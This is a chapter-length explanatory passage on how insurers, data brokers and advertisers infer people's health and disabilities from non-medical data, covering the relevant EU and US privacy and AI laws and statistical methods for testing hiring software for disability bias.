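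Insurers have nevertheless bought extensive data on people's lives. In 2018, Marshall Allen reported for ProPublica and NPR that data brokers were offering health insurers details such as people's education, income, marital status and purchases. One broker, LexisNexis, used 442 non-medical personal attributes to predict what a person's care would cost. Insurers said they used such data to find members who needed help, and LexisNexis said nobody should use it to set prices. Allen found no proof that an insurer had done so, though a scientist at one company told him he could not say it hadn't happened.

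In 2010, The Wall Street Journal reported that the American arm of the insurer Aviva had tested a model on 60,000 recent life insurance applicants. The model relied partly on consumer-marketing data to predict health risks in general, and Aviva found it a persuasive substitute for traditional methods such as blood and urine tests. This was a trial, not a case of an insurer rejecting someone because her shopping suggested a disability.

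The best-known dispute over social media involved the opposite inference, that someone was no longer ill. In 2009, Nathalie Blanchard, a Canadian on long-term leave for depression, said that the insurer Manulife had stopped her benefits after finding Facebook photographs of her enjoying herself at a party and on a beach holiday. Manulife said it would not end a valid claim solely because of something on a website. If her account is right, people at the company concluded from a few cheerful pictures that she had recovered. People with depression often have good days, so the photographs were poor evidence.

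American law removes much of a health insurer's reason to infer applicants' disabilities. Since 2014, the Affordable Care Act has required insurers selling to individuals and small employers to accept every applicant. They can vary premiums only by age, location, family size and tobacco use. Medicare Advantage plans must also accept eligible people whatever their health, and Medicare pays them more for members with certain recorded diagnoses. Medicare Advantage insurers may therefore profit both from discovering an illness, if a doctor records it, and from spending little on treating it.

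These protections do not cover most life, disability or long-term care insurance. These insurers can usually ask about health and charge more for higher risk, and the ADA generally allows this if they follow state law and do not use it as a pretext for discrimination. A 2021 Colorado law goes further and forbids insurers to use outside consumer data or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate, including on the basis of disability. Elsewhere, people turned down for life insurance may have little chance of learning whether their medical records or their shopping influenced the decision.

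## Selling and regulating inferred health information

Data brokers sell lists of people sorted by medical condition, so a company can learn about strangers' health without building a classifier. Brokers collect personal information from many sources and resell it, usually without dealing with the people it describes. This is legal in most of the United States.

### Lists of people with depression

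For *Data Brokers and the Sale of Americans' Mental Health Data* (2023), Kim, then at Duke University, told 37 data brokers that she was a researcher and asked what mental-health data they had for sale. Twenty-six replied, and 11 were willing to sell her the data she wanted. One directed her to lists titled "Anxiety Sufferers" and "Consumers with Clinical Depression in the United States", and advertised the names and postal addresses of people with bipolar disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder and other conditions.

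The lists were cheap. One firm charged $275 per thousand records with a minimum order of 5,000, so the smallest order cost $1,375, although the summary of Kim's report gives the price of that order as $275. Another firm quoted six cents a record for 435,780 records, or about $26,000.

The ten brokers who dealt most closely with Kim all asked what she wanted the data for, but she saw almost no sign that they checked her answer. The broker with the list of "Anxiety Sufferers" also asked to see the letter she would send. It rejected her first draft, which told recipients that someone at their address might have been diagnosed with depression or anxiety, for mentioning ailments. Her second draft offered help to anyone in the household who wanted mental-health resources. Forbidding any mention of ailments spares people an alarming letter, but it also keeps them from learning that they are on a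 list.

People disclose some of this information themselves. One broker claimed to have the largest sources of health data reported by consumers, who may have ticked a box in a survey without expecting anyone to sell the answer. Another sold "ailment predictions", which are strictly disability inferences only when they concern a lasting condition. It told Kim that these were 77% to 85% accurate when compared with pharmaceutical data. If 85% accuracy means that 85% of the people on a list have the condition, the list is very good. If it means a sensitivity and specificity of 85%, and 8% of adults have the condition, only about a third of the people on the list would have it. Kim could not find out how the brokers calculated such figures, and she recorded what sales staff offered without checking the lists against medical records.

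A California case shows that the trade continued after her study. In its California Privacy Protection Agency's *Order of Decision* (2025), the state's privacy regulator fined Datamasters, a Texas reseller, whose lists included these numbers of people:

| Condition | Postal addresses | Phone numbers | Email addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blindness or visual impairment | 2,317,141 | 1,062,145 | 623,592 |
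| Rheumatoid arthritis | 1,611,964 | 777,259 | 340,829 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 435,245 | 247,113 | 86,758 |
| All ailments | 13,537,899 | 6,454,306 | 2,947,445 |

Datamasters admitted buying and reselling such lists, but it was fined $45,000 for failing to register as a data broker, not for selling the addresses of two million people as blind or visually impaired. The order requires the company to stop selling Californians' information and delete what it holds, but does not describe how its suppliers decided who was blind.

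Kim warns that insurers could use mental-health lists to charge people more, and that scammers could use them to choose victims. Her precedent for the scams involves payday loan applicants, so the danger of scams against people on health lists is plausible but less well documented.

### BetterHelp and the search for similar people

BetterHelp, an online counselling service, asks new customers whether they have experienced depression or suicidal thoughts and whether they take medication. It promised to keep the answers private. According to the FTC, it then gave customers' email addresses, IP addresses and questionnaire information to Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest for advertising.

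BetterHelp also gave Facebook the email addresses of customers who had been in therapy before and told it to find similar people. To do this, a platform matches the addresses to its own accounts, looks for traits those accounts share, and shows the advertisement to other users who have them. The FTC alleged that BetterHelp gained tens of thousands of paying customers this way.

Facebook selected people who had told BetterHelp nothing, because they resembled people who had sought therapy. It did not need to conclude that anyone it selected was ill. Many people seek therapy for grief or a failing marriage, so the selection is a weak inference about disability. It still used customers' health information to find strangers who had never agreed to share their own.

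In July 2023 the FTC finalised an order that required BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million in partial refunds, banned it from sharing health data for advertising, and made it tell the companies that had received the data to delete it. Fortune (2023) reported that BetterHelp said settling was not an admission of wrongdoing.

### How browsing becomes an advertising segment

Advertisers usually don't need a person's name to target them, because a phone or browser carries identifiers, such as an advertising ID. Companies with trackers on many sites can record the pages visited under each identifier. A data supplier then labels the identifier based on those visits, purchases or places the phone has been. Everyone with the same label forms a segment, which advertisers pay to reach.

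The auction that follows takes milliseconds. The Markup's *From "Heavy Purchasers" of Pregnancy Tests to the Depression-Prone* (2023) gives the example of a reader who opens an article about depression because a close friend has it. As the page loads, an advertising platform offers the advertising space to bidders and sends them the page's subject, the reader's IP address and device ID, and often a rough location. A bidder for a drug company finds the ID in the segment "Health & Fitness::Depression (audience interest)", wins the auction, and shows the reader an advertisement for an antidepressant.

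The label in this example is accurate if it means only that the reader was interested in depression. It becomes a false disability inference if someone later treats the interest as a symptom. Other labels describe people's health directly. The Markup analysed a file of 650,000 segments from Xandr, an advertising platform owned by Microsoft. The segments included people with a "diagnosis" of hearing loss or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and people with a "propensity" for depression. The Markup found that some segments carried instructions not to use them in states with privacy laws. The name of one list of adults to target for an ADHD drug ended with "NO COLORADO".

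Microsoft took the file down after The Markup asked about it. The file dated from May 2021, so many of the segments may no longer exist. Their names alone do not show how accurate the segments were. Paul Bowers, a reader of The Markup, learned that a supermarket had him in a segment called "Tough Times", meant for older single people on low incomes, although he was married and comfortably off. He suspected that the company had judged him by the neighbourhood where he shopped.

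### What the platforms have removed

Advertising platforms have restricted some health-based targeting. Chen (2021) announced in *Updating Meta's Detailed Targeting options starting January 19, 2022* that Meta would stop letting advertisers choose audiences by interest in health causes such as "Chemotherapy" or "World Diabetes Day". Google's *Display & Video 360 targeting policies* forbid users of its ad-buying tool from targeting people by "inferred or actual sensitive information", including health.

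Since January 2025, Meta has also limited the data that businesses connected with medical conditions can send it. Foley Hoag's *Meta's New Advertising Rules* (2025), a law firm's guide for such businesses, explains that they can no longer tell Meta that a particular person bought a product or put it in an online basket. The guide suggests that companies could get round the rule by describing their products in terms of general wellness instead of a condition, or by advertising on platforms with looser rules.

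These changes remove labels that advertisers could select, but the software that decides who sees an advertisement can still learn from clicks. If people who watch captioned videos often click on an advertisement for hearing aids, the system can show it to more of them without using a segment called "hearing loss".

OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* describes a test of advertisements that began in the United States in February 2026 for users of the free plan and the cheapest paid plan. OpenAI says it keeps advertisements away from conversations about personal health and never gives advertisers a user's chats or memories. But if a user leaves personalisation and memory on, past chats and saved memories can influence which advertisements appear. Researchers found health information in the saved memories of about a third of the ChatGPT users they studied, but *Ads in ChatGPT* does not explain whether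 a remembered health detail could affect an advertisement beside a later chat about something else.

### Inferred conditions under European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data-protection law, bans processing special categories of data unless an exception applies. Health data is one of these categories, and the regulation's preamble lists disability as an example. The exceptions include explicit consent, medical care, and some duties under employment law.

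In *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that publishing the name of a person's partner counts as processing special-category data, because readers can deduce the person's sexual orientation from it. Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their own and their partner's private interests, and an ethics commission published much of this information online. The case arose after one man refused to file a declaration.

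The reasoning also covers health. Brennan's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"* lists health status among the traits that data may reveal indirectly. The CJEU applied the same approach in *Lindenapotheke* (2024), a case about a pharmacy that sold medicines on Amazon. It held that a customer's order for a pharmacy medicine is health data even if the medicine needs no prescription and the customer may be buying it for someone else.

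According to *The handling of sensitive data in online shops*, a commentary by the German law firm HÄRTING, the ban applies whether or not the inferred information is correct and whether or not the company was looking for it. An unrequested score for Parkinson's disease based on cursor movements would therefore count as health data in the EU, even for healthy people whom the classifier wrongly flagged.

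It is less clear when raw behavioural data become health data. Cursor movements can reveal Parkinson's disease, but a website that uses them only to find broken buttons does not reveal anyone's health. If the possibility of inference were enough, almost every log file would need explicit consent, and people would click through even more requests without reading them. If a company had to intend the inference, it could hold revealing data freely until it decided to analyse them. The court has rejected intention as a requirement, but it has not said precisely when the possibility of inference is enough.

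### The reform proposed in November 2025

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. A draft that leaked earlier that month would have limited the ban to data that directly reveal a sensitive trait, which would have undone the Lithuanian ruling for most inferences. The Commission dropped that change before publication, so the proposal would leave inferred health data within the ban.

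Two other parts of the proposal could still have weakened the protection. One would have changed the definition of personal data, so that the law might not cover information about a person when the company holding it could not identify them. Advertising firms that hold device IDs without names could have argued that this applied to their segments. A draft by the member states removed this change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups that had opposed the change.

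The second is a new exception for sensitive data that incidentally end up in AI training or operation. A developer would have to try to keep such data out and remove any it found. If removal took disproportionate effort, the developer would have to stop the data from appearing in the system's output. The exception would cover a company whose training text happens to contain people's remarks about their illnesses, but not one that sets out to infer illness.

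The package had not become law by mid-2026. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* reports that a separate clause, which would have confirmed that companies can rely on their "legitimate interests" to develop AI, failed in negotiations. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a commentary favouring the reform, regrets that member states followed the data-protection authorities' advice on another clause. Any version would also need the European Parliament's agreement.

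### The gap in American medical privacy

The privacy rule of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) binds health insurers, most care providers, and the contractors who handle data for them, but not a search engine, social network or data broker that infers depression from someone's shopping. Many Americans wrongly assume that HIPAA protects all their health information. One broker's sales representative told Kim that data outside HIPAA made it easier to go around the "red tape".

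The FTC can act against companies outside HIPAA, but the BetterHelp case depended heavily on the company's broken promises. The commission has less basis for acting against a business that promises nothing. A 2024 federal law bars data brokers from selling sensitive data, expressly including data on disability, to companies controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The law does not restrict sales to American insurers.

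Washington's My Health My Data Act, most of which took effect in March 2024, protects information that identifies a person's past, present or future physical or mental health. It expressly includes health information "derived or extrapolated from nonhealth information", including by algorithms or machine learning. A company needs consent to collect such data unless it needs them to provide what the customer asked for. It needs separate consent to share them and a signed authorisation to sell them. Unlike most state privacy laws, the act allows people to sue.

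If a search engine scored a Washington resident for Parkinson's disease without asking her, the score would fall under the act. The log of her cursor movements probably would not, until someone used it to assess her health. The act draws a line that European law leaves unclear, but it gives residents no say over the log that makes the inference possible.

The act does not protect people acting as employees. A worker whose employer infers an illness from her keystrokes would have to rely on employment law such as the ADA.

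Other states' laws protect less or are worded differently. Virginia's privacy law covers data revealing a "mental or physical health diagnosis", and a broker could argue that a 30% probability of depression is not a diagnosis. Maryland has banned the sale of sensitive data, including data that a company uses to identify someone's health status, since October 2025. Californians can now use a single request to ask every registered broker to delete their data, which explains why the regulator cared that Datamasters had not registered.

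### Rules written for AI

Besides privacy law, which governs the data, newer laws govern the software. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a typing rhythm. It would prohibit software that judged from a job applicant's voice whether she was anxious, but not software that judged this from her written answers. It also does not cover the Emotify test described earlier, which asks applicants to recognise emotions in other people's faces.

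A related ban stops companies from using biometric data to work out a person's race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, but it doesn't cover health or disability. An employer that inferred tremor from an applicant's mouse movements would face the GDPR's restrictions, but not this ban.

The act also lists high-risk uses of AI, including hiring, managing workers, supervising exams and pricing health insurance. Companies that supply such systems must examine their data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to begin in August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection* records that Parliament and member states agreed on 7 May 2026 to amend the act, and that Parliament approved the deal by 423 votes to 57. The duties for these uses now begin on 2 December 2027. Until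 then, disabled applicants in Europe must rely mainly on the GDPR and older laws against discrimination.

American states have moved sooner on hiring. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that discriminates against a protected group, including disabled people, even if the employer did not intend it. Employers must also tell applicants and workers when they use AI in employment decisions. A Texas law that took effect the same day instead bans AI built or used with intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a disparate impact is not enough by itself to prove that intent.

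California's civil-rights regulations, in force since October 2025, deal with disability most directly. They state that software measuring reaction time or dexterity may discriminate against people with certain disabilities, and that an employer may have to offer an accommodation. A game or puzzle that is likely to reveal a disability may count as a medical inquiry. Employers must keep related records for four years. Evidence that an employer tested its software for bias, or failed to, can count for or against the employer in court.

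New York City requires an annual independent bias audit of some hiring software, but the audit only has to compare results by sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool that rejected every blind applicant could pass. Colorado passed a broader law on high-risk AI in 2024, then postponed its start, which was originally set for February 2026.

### Why testing for bias needs the data that privacy law guards

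An employer ordinarily needs disability records to compare how software treats disabled and non-disabled applicants, but the law discourages collecting them. They are health data under the GDPR, and most American employers can gather them before making a job offer only through voluntary questions, for purposes such as affirmative action.

To address this, the AI Act lets a supplier of a high-risk system process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including artificial data, would not work. The supplier must restrict access to the data, must not share them with other companies, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias. The 2026 amendments extend the permission to others, such as companies that use high-risk systems. Mondaq reports that the EU's data-protection authorities wanted to limit it to cases of strict necessity where the bias could do serious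 harm.

Employers that are allowed to collect disability data may still not get enough of it, because applicants have good reason not to disclose a disability. Suppose that 10,000 people apply and 4%, or 400, report a disability, of whom 20 are blind. The software passes 30% of sighted applicants and, over the long run, would pass 20% of blind applicants. With only 20 blind applicants, chance can move their observed pass rate by about 17 percentage points either way, so the employer cannot tell whether a ten-point gap is due to chance. It would need around 150 blind applicants to do so, which means about 75,000 applications. Combining all disabled applicants into one group would hide the result for blind applicants.

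An outside body could hold the disability records for many employers and give them only the results of the comparison. Pooling the records would make the compared groups larger, and no recruiter would see an individual's answer. People would still have to trust the body enough to answer, and employers' tools and settings may differ too much for their data to be combined.

Inferring the missing disabilities, as some auditors infer race from names and addresses, would work poorly. The Facebook model of depression described earlier, set to wrongly flag 10% of people without the condition, would produce a flagged group in which 36% had depression and an unflagged group in which 14% did. If software passed depressed applicants ten percentage points less often than others, the flagged group's pass rate would be only about two points lower than the unflagged group's. The auditor would miss most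 of the harm and would also have created a list of people suspected of depression.

### Tests that change one signal

A tester could run matched pairs of applicants, like those in the résumé experiments, through an employer's software without any disability records. The two applicants in each pair would differ in only one feature, such as a year without work, a slow response time, or the errors that speech recognition makes with a deaf speaker.

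Suppose that a tester adds a one-year gap to copies of 1,000 applications. In 60 pairs only the original passes, and in 10 pairs only the copy with the gap does. If the gap made no difference, the 70 changed results should split about evenly. A standard test for paired results squares the difference and divides by the total:

(60 − 10)² / (60 + 10) ≈ 35.7

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than one time in twenty, so this result is very strong evidence that the gap matters. It puts an applicant at a disadvantage of five percentage points on average. A thousand applications were enough because each copy was compared with its own original, whereas the employer in the earlier example had to compare different people.

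The result describes a gap, not a disability. To estimate the harm to a group, the tester also has to know how common the signal is inside and outside it:

difference between groups ≈ effect of the signal × (share of disabled applicants with it − share of others with it)

In the earlier invented example of long illness, 60% of the people who had been ill and 10% of the others had a gap, so the difference would be 5 × (0.6 − 0.1), or 2.5 percentage points. The shares can come from a public survey, so the employer doesn't have to ask its applicants.

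The method detects only the effects of changes the tester thinks to make. A model may react to a combination, such as a gap, a change of career and a move to part-time work, but not to any one of them alone. Editing a file also cannot reproduce everything that happens to a disabled person, such as a screen reader failing to announce the "submit" button, or having to give up on an application after asking for captions.

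Disabled people can find such problems by trying the system, and an employer can pay volunteers to do this with their informed consent. Twenty testers are too few to measure a pass rate but may be enough to discover that nobody using a screen reader can finish the test. Volunteers who know the technology well may finish a test that other applicants could not, so a volunteer's success is weaker evidence about accessibility than a failure.

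Both kinds of test require access to the employer's system, which a rejected applicant usually lacks. The Workday case shows that a company may also be able to keep its own test results confidential. A law requiring companies to publish paired tests for common signals, such as employment gaps, would give applicants some of this evidence without anyone having to disclose a disability. Companies might tune their software to pass the published tests, so the tester would have to vary the signals and keep some secret until the test.
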